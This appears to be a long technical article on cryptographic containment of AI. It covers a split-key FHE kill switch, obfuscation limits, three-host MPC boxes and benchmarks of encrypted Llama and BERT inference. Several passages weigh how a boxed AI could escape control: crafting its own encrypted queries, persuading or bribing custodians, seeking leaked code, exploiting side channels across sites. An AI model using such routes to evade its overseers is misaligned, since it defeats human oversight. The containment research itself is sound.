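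It can still add them up. It combines the ciphertexts as the host did in the toy sum, and the payroll office decrypts the total. Reading the salaries would not help, because the steps are the same whatever the numbers are. The agent can even apply a rule that depends on them, such as a raise of 1,000 for everyone who earns less than 40,000. For each employee it computes an encrypted bit c, which is 1 if the salary is below the limit and 0 otherwise, and then adds 1,000 × c to the salary. In general, to choose between two results u and v, it computes both and combines them as

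c × u + (1 − c) × v.

The agent does the work for both cases and never learns which one applied.

Suppose an encrypted letter arrives, and the agent has to pay a bill, write back, call a lawyer or do nothing. It could run another model on the letter under encryption, even a copy of itself, and that copy would understand the letter. But the copy's advice comes out encrypted, so the agent cannot follow it. The formula above can blend two numbers, but not two actions such as calling a lawyer and doing nothing. Someone with the key has to decrypt at least the choice of action. With four options, the agent learns up to two bits about the letter from that choice, and it could learn up to 200 from a hundred such choices about the same file. An agent that handles ciphertexts can therefore follow a procedure that people fixed in advance without seeing the contents, but it learns something about them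 each time it has to act on them.

An agent that cannot read the data it works on can still do harm. Like the host that tampered with the toy sum, an agent that knows which ciphertext belongs to which employee could raise someone's salary by an exact amount without knowing the salary.

### A kill switch made from a split key

The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes using encryption to make it easy to disable an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can. Its developers would train and run the AGI entirely under FHE, then split the key among n custodians so that any m of them could use it together. The custodians would monitor the AGI's inputs and outputs. If it behaved badly, they would destroy enough shares of the key to make the key unrecoverable.

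A straight line can show how such a split works. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a secret random amount at each step, say 3. The custodians get its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its starting height, while a single point fits a line from any starting height. Real schemes use modular arithmetic, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key, and use curves instead of lines for larger quorums. With n custodians and a quorum of m, the custodians have to destroy n − m + 1 shares to disable the AI, which is four shares when there are seven custodians and a quorum of four.

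By the correctness condition, the AI understands whatever the custodians encrypt for it as well as it would without encryption. The proposer believes that the scheme still keeps the AI from understanding the outside world, because it can only make sense of data that the custodians have encrypted. But the custodians don't fully control what it reads. In schemes like the toy one, the pair (0, 100 × m) decrypts to the digit m under every key, since any key times 0 is 0. The host can therefore write its own queries without any share of the key, and needs the key only to read the replies. A designer could fix this by having the encrypted program ignore any query that lacks a code only the custodians can compute. The custodians would then control what information reaches the AI.

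### Why the proposal calls for obfuscation

If the custodians combine their shares on one machine, that machine holds the whole key. Anyone who copies the key can decrypt the AI's output from then on, even if the custodians later destroy their shares. The proposer therefore wants the custodians to combine their shares inside an obfuscated program, which people can run but not reverse-engineer.

For a simple quorum, threshold decryption can do this without obfuscation. Suppose two custodians hold 3 and 4, which add up to the key, 7, and want to decrypt the toy ciphertext (89, 124). The first computes 3 × 89 = 267 and the second computes 4 × 89 = 356. These add up to 623, the number the hospital subtracted earlier, so the answer is again 5, and nobody has had to assemble the key. In a real scheme, each custodian also adds a small random error, because otherwise anyone could divide 267 by 89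 and learn that custodian's share of the key.

But threshold decryption cannot stop a quorum from decrypting something it should not. To prevent that, the kill switch needs an obfuscated program that holds the key and decrypts only when certain conditions are met, much like the limited key that Christiano wanted. *MachinaIO*, Sora and Enrico's project proposal from the Ethereum Foundation, describes how to keep such a program small. The host runs the main computation under FHE and attaches a short proof that it did so correctly. The obfuscated program only checks the proof and decrypts the result, so the AI itself does not need to be obfuscated.

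Whether anyone can obfuscate even that much depends on what the obfuscation must guarantee. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) studied the ideal version, which they call a virtual black box. The obfuscated program does the same job as the original without becoming unreasonably large or slow, and its code reveals nothing that people couldn't learn by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program, a result that came up in the debate over Christiano's box.

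Their argument starts with two programs and two secret random strings, α and β, each of which can be 128 bits long. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only query C and D would have to guess α to tell C from a dummy that always returns zeros, and each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. If they have the code, however scrambled, they can give C to D as input, and D will return 1 for the real C and almost certainly 0 for the dummy. The code therefore reveals something that queries could not. The rest of the proof combines C and D into a single program.

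Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and it does not show that a particular decryption program is impossible to obfuscate. But they also constructed encryption schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, even though anyone who has a program that encrypts with the key can recover the key from it. A designer who wants to hide a key inside a program therefore needs an argument that this specific program keeps it hidden.

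The same paper introduced a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which the kill switch would use. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that an obfuscator with unlimited time could easily meet this requirement by replacing each program with the alphabetically first one of that size that does the same job, so that equivalent programs come out identical. The definition of iO does not mention keys, so to show that iO hides a key, a designer typically has to find another program that behaves identically but does not contain the key.

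### How practical obfuscation is in 2026

Cryptographers worked out in 2020 how to build iO from assumptions most of them find reasonable. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called the result amazing in theory but nowhere near practical, with simple calculations taking several days. iO is still far from practical. In June 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called the running times "literally galactic", according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*. With cautious security settings, some schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run.

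The Machina iO team at the Ethereum Foundation has built a prototype obfuscator. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a four-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file. A program with four bits of input has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table could describe everything it does. The prototype was also incomplete. Suegami (2025) said in a June talk, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, that it encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole program, and that its settings might be too optimistic to be secure.

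The program that Sora and Enrico describe would have to read a proof of more than 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits, but their implementation handled only a few bits. To match the security proof, some parameters would also have to grow in proportion to 2^L, where L is the number of input bits. The team has set that problem aside until it has an application ready for real use. PSE's *Machina iO*, the team's roadmap for 2026, lists the work as 10% complete, with a first-quarter task still in progress. Its goal for the third quarter is 64 input bits, enough for eight letters of text.

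The theory has progressed. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) redesigned a step that took most of the running time in earlier schemes, and they estimate that it is now at least 2^118 times faster. Other steps now take most of the time, and the paper's June 2026 revision still describes iO as "far from practical". The scheme also depends on two assumptions, all-product LWE, which is new, and evasive LWE, some versions of which researchers have already broken.

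Nobody has shown that obfuscation has to add this much overhead. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2024) proved, under a standard assumption, that an efficient iO scheme must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a million gates, that is about 50,000 extra, ignoring constants. This bound is far below the size of a 50 GB file, so it leaves room for large improvements, though that isn't evidence that anyone will make them soon.

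### Stolen copies and unreliable custodians

One commenter on the kill-switch post argued that a power switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job, and that the switch was never the weak part. The proposer's best reply was that a power switch can't disable a stolen copy of an ordinary model. Every copy of the encrypted model depends on the same key, so destroying the shares of that key disables them all.

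This works only if nobody has already collected m shares. A share is data, so a custodian who claims to have destroyed one may have kept a copy. The commenter also suggested that the AI might persuade someone to pass its source code to people who would not use FHE. The proposer answered that the weights are useless without the key. That is true, but a rival with the training code and data could train a new model without encryption at far lower cost.

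In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting the off-switch in the hardware. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small security circuits that block its use without a signed licence. The model would run without the overhead of FHE, and the licence issuer could turn the model back on after a false alarm. But a thief could run stolen weights on chips that lack the switch, and the split key protects better against that threat.

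Raising m makes the key harder to steal but makes it easier for a few careless or hostile custodians to destroy the system, because stealing the key takes m shares and disabling the AI takes n − m + 1. If each of seven custodians independently has a 10% chance of turning corrupt, the chance that four or more do is about 1 in 370. But they all watch the output of the same AI, so an argument or a bribe that works on one may work on others. Another commenter pointed out that people have to see the decrypted output to notice that something is wrong, which makes them the most vulnerable part of the system. The proposer agreed, and hoped that keeping the custodians anonymous would at least make them hard to threaten.

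Existing FHE systems have the same problem. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) note in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* that these systems rely on committees that hold shares of a secret, and that rising hardware costs make the committees smaller and collusion more likely. According to a draft passage in Sora and Enrico's proposal, members could also meet secretly to decrypt data, and nobody would have an immediate way to find out. Suegami and Bottazzi would replace the committee with an obfuscated program, created in a one-time process that is secure as long as at least one participant is honest. But a kill switch built this way would have no custodians holding shares, and anyone could copy the program. The program would have to require proof that a public record, such as a blockchain, had authorised each decryption. Whoever controls the record could then stop the AI by withholding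 authorisation.

Custodians also have to be willing to act. Destroying the key permanently destroys the model and everything its developers spent on training it, even if the alarm was false. One commenter imagined an AI that is helpful "beyond our wildest dreams" until people rely on it to run the world. The custodians would then have to weigh a certain and enormous loss against a suspicion, and the proposer admits that nobody has settled which behaviour should count as malignant. A milder option is for n − m + 1 custodians to refuse to decrypt, which makes the AI's output unreadable until they change their minds. They would need to destroy their shares only if they feared theft or coercion.

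The commercial pressure would start much earlier. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, another forum post, argues that the companies best able to build such a system have the strongest financial reasons not to. It would take major breakthroughs to make encrypted training only ten times as expensive as ordinary training, and even then a company would need ten times its current computing budget. The person who proposed the kill switch also expects that an encrypted AGI couldn't compete with an ordinary one.

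### The power of the key holders

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* also argues that if containment worked, whoever held the keys and ran the safety tests would decide whether and when to release a superintelligent system. Its author thinks this could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI, even if the key holders meant well, because no single company or government should have so much leverage.

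The same post suggests spreading the power with threshold keys. Representatives of different countries or institutions would each hold a share of the key, and at least m of them would have to agree to decrypt anything. They would also run the AI jointly through MPC. The same group could hold both the keys and the computers, or one group could hold the keys and another the computers. Using two groups is harder to coordinate, but it also makes it harder for any one party to take control. The author estimates that MPC would multiply the computational overhead of FHE by about another hundred or more. It seems the parties could avoid much of this by using threshold decryption only for the results and letting one host do the rest under FHE, though that host could then refuse to run the AI or tamper with its answers.

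Threshold keys help only if the holders are independent. With nine governments and a quorum of five, any five could use the AI against the other four. Raising the quorum to nine would prevent this, but each government could then shut the system down or demand concessions in return for its cooperation. Obfuscation could in principle restrict what even a unanimous group can do. In their draft, Sora and Enrico imagine an AI trained on encrypted medical records whose owners allow it to design cancer drugs but not deadly viruses. The obfuscated program would decrypt only results that came with a proof that they followed the owners' rules. Someone would still have to write a test that distinguishes cures from weapons, which is the same kind of problem that Christiano's plan left unsolved.

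## Splitting a program across three computers that cannot read it

Every encrypted box described so far relies on the unproven assumption that a lattice problem is hard. In July 2026 Lysandre Terrisse proposed on LessWrong to replace FHE with MPC, which can hide a program without any unproven assumption about hardness. Terrisse had been working on an encrypted box since 2023. An earlier post, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, relied on an encryption scheme that runs only on quantum computers, in which Terrisse later found a flaw. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson discovered the MPC protocols in the 1980s, and Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård discovered them independently in the same decade.

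In the proposal, the owner of a dangerous program splits its code into three shares and sends one to each of three hosts. The hosts jointly run a fixed, public interpreter on the shares, much as the single host does in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. Each host then sends its share of the result back to the owner, who combines the shares. No host sees the program or its output.

### Adding and multiplying shares

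The owner splits a number the way the kill switch's dealer split a key. The secret is a straight line's starting height, and each host gets the line's height at a different step. Here the arithmetic is modulo 7, so results wrap round to a number from 0 to 6.

To share the secret 3, the owner picks a random slope, 2, which gives the line 3 + 2x. Its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 7 and 9, which wrap round to 5, 0 and 2. To share the secret 1, the owner picks the slope 4, and the line 1 + 4x gives 5, 2 and 6 after wrapping.

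A single share again reveals nothing about the secret. For each of the seven possible secrets, a different slope would give the first host its 5, and all slopes were equally likely. Unlimited computing power would not help the host, because the share does not contain the information needed to rule out any secret. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security.

To add the two secrets, each host adds its own two shares. The results are 3, 2 and 1, which lie on the line 4 + 6x, and 4 is the sum of the secrets 3 and 1. The hosts do not have to send each other anything.

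Multiplication is harder. If each host multiplies its two shares, the results are 4, 0 and 5. These encode the right answer, 3 × 1 = 3, but they lie on a curve. Multiplying the two lines gives

(3 + 2x)(1 + 4x) = 3 + 14x + 8x²,

which modulo 7 is the parabola 3 + x². It takes three points to determine a parabola, so the three hosts together could still recover the answer. But multiplying two such products would give a curve that takes five points to determine, and there are only three hosts. They therefore have to get back to a straight line after each multiplication, which requires communication.

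They do this with a random number that none of them knows, say 2. Beforehand, they jointly create two sets of shares of it. The shares in the first set are 3, 3 and 2, which lie on a random parabola, and those in the second are 5, 1 and 4, which lie on a random line. Each host adds its parabola share to its share of the product and announces the result. The results are 0, 3 and 0. The parabola through them has a starting height of three times the first minus three times the second plus the third, which is −9 and wraps round to 5. Everyone now knows that the product plus the random number is 5, but since nobody knows the random number, this reveals nothing about the product. Each host then subtracts its line share from 5. This leaves them with 0, 4 and 1, which lie on the line 3 + 4x, whose starting height is the product, 3.

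The hosts can prepare the random numbers before the program starts, so each multiplication during the run takes only one exchange of messages. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share an exchange. Speed therefore depends on how many multiplications have to happen one after another. Adding hosts also helps, because more points can determine a more complicated curve, which lets the hosts multiply several times before they have to return to a line.

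### The demonstration on one computer

Terrisse tested the protocol on cellular automata, grids of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together by a fixed rule. Some, including Rule 110 and Conway's Game of Life, can carry out any computation, so a grid can hold a program. These tests used a number system with four elements, in which 1 + 1 is 0, instead of the one with seven.

Rule 110 ran at about 4,000 steps a second on a row of 256 cells. Rule 60, which needs only additions, ran at about 133,000. Breeder 1, a Game of Life pattern, took about one second per step, three times as long as without protection.

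One program on one machine simulated all three hosts and kept their shares in separate lists. Messages between hosts moved data only within that machine's memory, so the tests did not measure network delay. They also did not test isolation, since anyone with access to the machine could have combined the lists. The tests show that the arithmetic works and roughly how much computation it takes.

### What the hosts must not do

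The guarantee needs at least three hosts. With only two, information-theoretic protocols can add bits but not multiply them, so they cannot run a general program. With three hosts, no two may collude. If the first two compare their shares of the secret 3, which are 5 and 0, they can double the first share, subtract the second and get 10, which wraps round to 3. A larger group can tolerate more collusion. With five hosts and a parabola instead of a line, it takes three hosts to recover the secret.

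In Christiano's box, the host's behavior looks the same from outside whatever program it runs, up to a tiny error ε. In Terrisse's box, ε is zero, but only for each site alone. An observer with instruments at two sites could combine what leaks from each and recover the program. The proposal therefore assumes that no information leaks from one site to another.

That assumption is hard to guarantee. Terrisse gives the example of a US military cipher machine that used one-time pads, a form of encryption with perfect secrecy. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that the machine emitted radio spikes that revealed the message. Terrisse guessed that there was about a 95% chance a superintelligence would find a flaw in the earlier quantum box, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved the design.

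The hosts must also follow the protocol. Suppose that in the exchange above, the first host announces 1 instead of 0. The starting height then comes out as 1 instead of 5, and the new shares are 3, 0 and 4. These still lie on a line, so the other hosts cannot tell that anything is wrong, but the line starts at 6 instead of 3. The first host has changed the result by a known amount without learning the result itself. The original protocols include extra steps against cheating, which Terrisse's simplified version leaves out.

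MPC therefore relies on people and buildings to keep the shares apart, whereas FHE relies on a mathematical problem being hard. This gives MPC a clear advantage if someone stores the data, because a future breakthrough could decrypt an FHE ciphertext saved today, while one host's shares will never reveal anything by themselves. But two hosts that kept their old shares can combine them to recover the data, even years later. Three hosts that belong to one company, or whose software has the same security hole, offer little more protection than one.

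The links between the sites must be private too, since someone who reads enough of the traffic can reconstruct the secrets. Ordinary encryption on the links would make security depend again on the assumption that some computation is too hard for an attacker. One-time pads would avoid that assumption, but they use up one bit of random key for every bit sent. Terrisse proposes connecting each pair of sites by a single, heavily guarded wire.

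### Distance between the sites and time spent waiting

Terrisse recommends putting the computers at least one kilometre apart, though this may not be enough. Covert channels carry information by unintended means, such as radio noise. Researchers have confirmed some that work over distances of up to 87.5 metres, and suspect that others reach hundreds of metres. Shielding, jamming and underground sites would reduce the risk further. But the farther apart the computers are, the longer they wait for each other's messages.

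The proposal's figure of about 0.05 seconds for the delay between opposite sides of the Earth assumes a signal travelling at the speed of light in a straight line through the planet. A fibre-optic cable would have to run about 20,000 kilometres around it, and light is slower in glass, so a message would take about 0.1 seconds. Each step of Rule 110 multiplies three neighbouring cells together, which takes two multiplications in a row and therefore two exchanges between hosts. Hosts that far apart could manage at most five steps a second instead of 4,000.

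For a language model, the delay depends on how many rounds of communication each token takes. Language models are transformers, which alternate large matrix multiplications with smaller operations such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. On an ordinary chip the matrix multiplications take most of the time. Under MPC the hosts can do a whole matrix multiplication in one round, and the smaller operations become the bottleneck. Softmax, for instance, needs the exponential function. A common approximation is

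eˣ ≈ (1 + x/32)³²,

which takes five squarings in a row, since 2⁵ = 32. Each squaring is a multiplication of shared numbers and needs its own round. Softmax also has to find the largest score, which takes many comparisons, and comparing two shared numbers is much more work than adding them.

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, give a formula for the total time of a run with two servers:

time = computation + 2 × data / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time,

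where "data" is the amount that each server sends. They apply it to BERT-base, a small model with 12 layers, reading a text of 128 tokens. The computation takes 1.02 seconds and each server sends 0.891 GB. On a link that carries 1 GB per second with a round trip of half a millisecond, they project a total of 3.36 seconds. Sending the data accounts for 1.78 seconds of this, which leaves about 0.56 seconds of waiting. That implies around 1,115 rounds, or 93 per layer.

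At 93 rounds per layer, a model with 32 layers would need about 3,000 rounds for each token it generates. This is a rough estimate, since newer models use somewhat different operations. With sites one kilometre apart, light in a cable takes about 0.01 milliseconds for a round trip, so the distance would add only 0.03 seconds per token, though network equipment would add more. With a round trip of 4 milliseconds, which Ma and colleagues use for a long-distance link, the delay would be 12 seconds per token. With sites on opposite sides of the Earth, it would be 10 minutes per token, and an answer of 100 tokens would take almost 17 hours. The delay is therefore acceptable at the separation Terrisse recommends, but not with hosts on different continents, which governments that distrust each other might want.

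Better protocols can reduce the number of rounds. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a small model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. When the servers compared numbers by splitting them into bits, one prediction took 1,727 rounds and 481 MB. A technique called function secret sharing (FSS) reduced this to 90 rounds and 41.5 MB. Keeping only the drug secret, and redesigning the model to take advantage of this, reduced the totals further to 37 rounds and about half a megabyte. A box for a dangerous AI could not use that last reduction, because it has to hide the weights.

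### Language models under MPC

The hosts of a boxed language model could know its architecture, meaning the sequence of operations, and hold only shares of the weights and the prompt, so the box would not need to run the model inside a cellular automaton. Engineers have already built systems that work this way, but to protect customers' prompts and companies' models rather than to contain an AI.

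*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) was the first to run a model with 7 billion weights, LLaMA-7B, under MPC. It used three servers and kept both the weights and the prompt secret. Like Terrisse's box, it assumes that the servers follow the protocol and that no two of them collude. With an eight-token prompt, the first token took 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of communication, even though each server had 1 TB of memory and the round trip between servers was only 0.1 milliseconds. In the paper's example, the system produced the same tokens as the unprotected model.

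BumbleBee, a later system, needs only two parties, but it combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption, so its security again depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. SIGMA, from 2024, uses two servers and function secret sharing. A third party, the dealer, prepares a pair of keys for each comparison. The servers add a random mask to the secret number and reveal the masked result. Each server then applies its own key to it and gets a share of the answer without further messages. The dealer has to be trusted, and each key works only once.

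*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) collects results from 62 systems that run transformers under encryption or MPC, and projects the resources they would need for larger models. The table gives its figures for the three systems above.

| System | Who computes | Time per token, 7–13 billion weights | Data exchanged per token | One-time keys | Projected time per token, 70 billion weights |
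|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s | 2.1 GB | None | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 s | 5.6 GB | None | About 2.3 hours |
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | 255–419 GB | About 2 minutes, plus 1.4 TB of keys |

These numbers are hard to compare. PUMA's figure is for the second token, which is quicker than the first, and SIGMA's leaves out the time to make and deliver the keys. For a model with 70 billion weights, sending the keys would take about 20 minutes on a fast local network, ten times as long as the computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about 8 minutes per token for BumbleBee instead of nearly 14. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems.

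Ma and colleagues, who improved on SIGMA, report the fastest of these results for a model of this size. Their system ran Llama-3.1-8B on a 64-token prompt in 10.6 seconds, compared with 12.5 for SIGMA on the same hardware, and used 160 GB of keys instead of 175. Every new token needs fresh keys, so a longer answer would use terabytes of them. The 10.6 seconds excludes the delays of a real network. BERT-base took 1.15 seconds without those delays, but was projected to take 3.36 seconds on a local network and 9.94 on a long-distance link.

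FSS gains this speed by giving up the property that attracted Terrisse to MPC. FuseFSS is proven secure only against observers with limited computing power, so it relies on a hardness assumption, though not one about lattices. By default, it also treats the model's weights as public and hides only the user's data. Of the systems in the table, PUMA is the closest to Terrisse's box.

Progress on model size has stalled. According to Das and colleagues, the largest ordinary model that anyone has run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. The largest public models have more than a trillion. CryptoMoE handles 16.4 billion weights but uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check and protect AI services, reports that most tests of cryptographic methods still stop at models the size of BERT.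 Few systems address cheating by hosts. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol, and only four are designed for parties that may not.

Some newer systems are much faster because they do part of the work without cryptographic protection. MOSAIC splits a model with 72 billion weights so that three untrusted GPUs do most of the matrix multiplications without being able to read the model or the prompt. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fourth, trusted GPU handles the rest in 43 milliseconds per token. The paper's own system needs only 19 to 27 milliseconds of trusted work, but it exposes the weights to the untrusted side. Both systems can protect a customer's prompt, but neither would contain an AI well, because the trusted GPU processes the AI's intermediate results unencrypted. The AI could still exploit any flaws or side channels in that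 chip.

### Why one estimate is threefold and another a hundredfold

Terrisse's threefold figure compares MPC with no protection. The previous section's estimate of a hundredfold or more is for adding MPC on top of FHE. The forum post *FHE Can't Save Us* puts the overhead of FHE alone at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times, so the combined overhead would be at least 100,000 times.

The hundredfold estimate also depends on the number of parties. According to the post, the work in protocols based on secret sharing can grow with the square or cube of that number. Ignoring constants, that is a factor of 9 to 27 for three parties and 81 to 729 for nine.

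Other programs would probably slow down by more than the threefold figure. Three hosts each process a share of every cell, so a single machine that simulates them should do three times the work even if the program only adds. A total slowdown of three leaves almost no time for the multiplications, which suggests that the unprotected version spent much of its time on something other than arithmetic. A real network would add delay, although *Federated Inference* (2026) found that a substantial part of MPC's overhead comes from computation and remains without a network. In one set of its measurements, going from two parties to five made a model almost four times slower.

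Terrisse is right that MPC multiplies the number of basic operations only by a constant, but for language models that constant is large. An ordinary chip can compare two numbers in one step, while MPC has to work through their bits or use up a key. Das and colleagues estimate that running a model with 70 billion weights under MPC or FHE takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as running it unprotected. If the unprotected model takes 50 milliseconds per token, the 27 minutes projected for PUMA would be about 32,000 times as long.

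Terrisse also says that MPC is several orders of magnitude faster than FHE. The published gap is smaller for language models. According to Das and colleagues, one FHE system takes about 28 minutes per token for a single query, roughly ten times as long as PUMA, although the FHE system ran on GPUs and PUMA ran on ordinary processors.

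## Running Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts

The fastest FHE systems of 2026 need far less than 28 minutes per token. Most of them run Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion weights in 32 layers. It is small by current standards, but larger models share its basic design, so it shows where the overhead of encryption comes from. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Themis, in enough detail to follow a prompt through it.

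### From prompt to ciphertext

In the hospital example, the hospital's own computer first splits the record into tokens and uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 128 tokens becomes 524,288 numbers. The hospital encrypts these numbers and sends them to the server, along with public keys that the server needs for some operations. It keeps the secret key. The developer therefore has to give the hospital a copy of the table, which is part of the model. The table covers 128,256 possible tokens and takes up about 1 GB.

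Themis uses CKKS, an FHE scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. Its security depends on ring-LWE. CKKS works with decimal numbers and gives slightly inexact results, which neural networks tolerate well. One ciphertext has 32,768 slots, each holding one number, so the whole prompt fits into 16 ciphertexts. When the server adds or multiplies two ciphertexts, it does so in all the slots at once, which spreads the time for one slow operation over 32,768 numbers.

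Ciphertexts are still large. With Themis's settings, one can take up about 40 MB, about 600 times the 64 KB its contents would take unencrypted.

### Multiplying by the weights

The server can multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot and rotate a ciphertext, which moves every value the same number of places. It cannot pick out a single value. Matrix multiplication has to work within these limits.

Suppose a layer multiplies the encrypted pair (5, 6) by a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The right answer is (1 × 5 + 2 × 6, 3 × 5 + 4 × 6), or (17, 39). The server reads the matrix along its diagonals, which are (1, 4) and (2, 3). It multiplies the first diagonal by (5, 6) and gets (5, 24). Then it rotates the encrypted pair to (6, 5), multiplies it by the second diagonal and gets (12, 15). The two results add up to (17, 39). For a matrix A with D diagonals, the general rule is

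Ax = D₀(A) ⊙ x + D₁(A) ⊙ ρ(x) + … + D_{D−1}(A) ⊙ ρ^{D−1}(x),

where D_k(A) is the diagonal that starts k places along, ρ is a rotation by one place, and ⊙ multiplies slot by slot.

The server has to arrange the unencrypted weights in diagonals and encode them as polynomials before it can multiply them by a ciphertext. This preparation was the slowest step when Fan and colleagues adapted THOR, an earlier system for the much smaller model BERT-base, to Llama-3-8B. In their breakdown of one layer's matrix products, encoding the weights took 28 of 44 seconds. The layer needed 425,984 encoded pieces, and the server could rarely reuse one. Themis arranges the numbers so that the server can reuse the same encoded weights for many tokens. This cut the time for multiplying by a layer's weights from 41.4 seconds to 5.3.

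Two of the matrix products in each layer, both in attention, don't involve weights. The first compares each token with the earlier ones, and the second uses the result to combine information from them. Both sides of each product depend on the prompt, so both are encrypted, and each multiplication takes more computation.

### Polynomials in place of softmax and normalisation

CKKS has no operation for exponentials, division or square roots, all of which Llama needs. They appear in softmax, in a normalisation step that divides each token's numbers by their typical size, and in an activation function called SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The server replaces these functions with polynomials that approximate them over the range of inputs the designers expect. A polynomial with higher powers of x can approximate a function more closely, but it takes more multiplications.

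Softmax is hard to compute under encryption because exponentials of large scores vary enormously. Themis therefore computes it for scaled-down scores, then corrects the result by repeated doubling. Suppose two scores give the proportions 1/4 and 3/4. Doubling both scores would change the proportions to 1/10 and 9/10. The server can get these by squaring the old proportions, which gives 1/16 and 9/16, and dividing each by their sum, 10/16. In most layers Themis divides the scores by four at the start and performs this doubling step twice. The last layer has a wider range of scores and needs five doublings.

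Every multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, which the server has to restore by bootstrapping. More steps make an approximation more precise, but they use up this capacity faster and trigger more bootstrapping, which takes most of the running time in many systems (Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues, 2026).

Some functions suit a different scheme. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses CKKS for the exponentials in softmax, where the server handles many numbers at once, and TFHE for the division, which involves a single number with a wide range. TFHE can look up a function's value in a table while it bootstraps. In the paper's test with 1,024 scores, softmax took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone and 22.2 seconds with both.

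After the last layer, the server returns its encrypted result and the hospital decrypts it. Either the hospital or the server still has to turn the final 4,096 numbers into a score for each of the 128,256 possible tokens and pick one. The hospital could do this if it had the weights for that step, or the server could do it under encryption. In *MOAI* (2026), finding the highest score took 2.5 seconds on a GPU.

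### Why extreme values raise the cost

A few of the numbers inside a language model are far larger than the rest. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that inputs to normalisation reached 2,244 in Llama-2-7B, an older model of similar size. An ordinary chip handles such a number as easily as any other, but under encryption it means more computation for every number, because the server cannot tell which slots hold the large ones and has to process them all the same way.

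One reason is that the polynomials have to stay accurate over a wider range. According to a standard bound that Fan and colleagues use, a range ten times as wide may require a polynomial with ten times the degree.

The other reason is bootstrapping, which in CKKS works well only on numbers between −1 and 1. The server can divide everything by 2,244 beforehand and multiply it back afterwards, but this also multiplies the error by 2,244, or about 2¹¹. Park and colleagues aim for errors of at most 2⁻¹², the level at which their simulations showed no loss of quality. They would therefore need bootstrapping accurate to 23 bits instead of 12, which is much slower.

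The designers avoid this by changing what the model processes. Some extreme values appear when the model first processes certain special tokens, so the designers put a few of these tokens in front of every prompt. The tokens are the same for all users, so the server can process them once, unencrypted. Adding them reduced the maximum from 2,244 to 7.65, which takes up only three bits of precision. Other extreme values always occur at the same positions in the list of 4,096 numbers. A change of coordinates spreads them out, much as (8, 0, 0, 0) can become (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half the maximum. The designers build the reverse change into the neighbouring weights, so the model's answers stay the same.

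The expected ranges come from sample texts. Fan and colleagues found similar ranges in two large collections of English text and widened them by 20% as a safety margin. An unusual prompt, or one designed to do so, could still exceed them. A polynomial can be wildly wrong outside its range, so the output could be nonsense, and the server would not detect the problem.

### Running times and accuracy

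Published times cover two tasks. The model first reads the prompt (prefill), processing all its tokens together, and then generates the answer one token at a time.

| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base reads 128 tokens | One A100 | 602 s |
| THOR-style baseline | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 1,651.9 s |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s |
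| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B reads 4,096 tokens, the last 128 encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B generates one token | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B generates one token | One A100 | 97 s |

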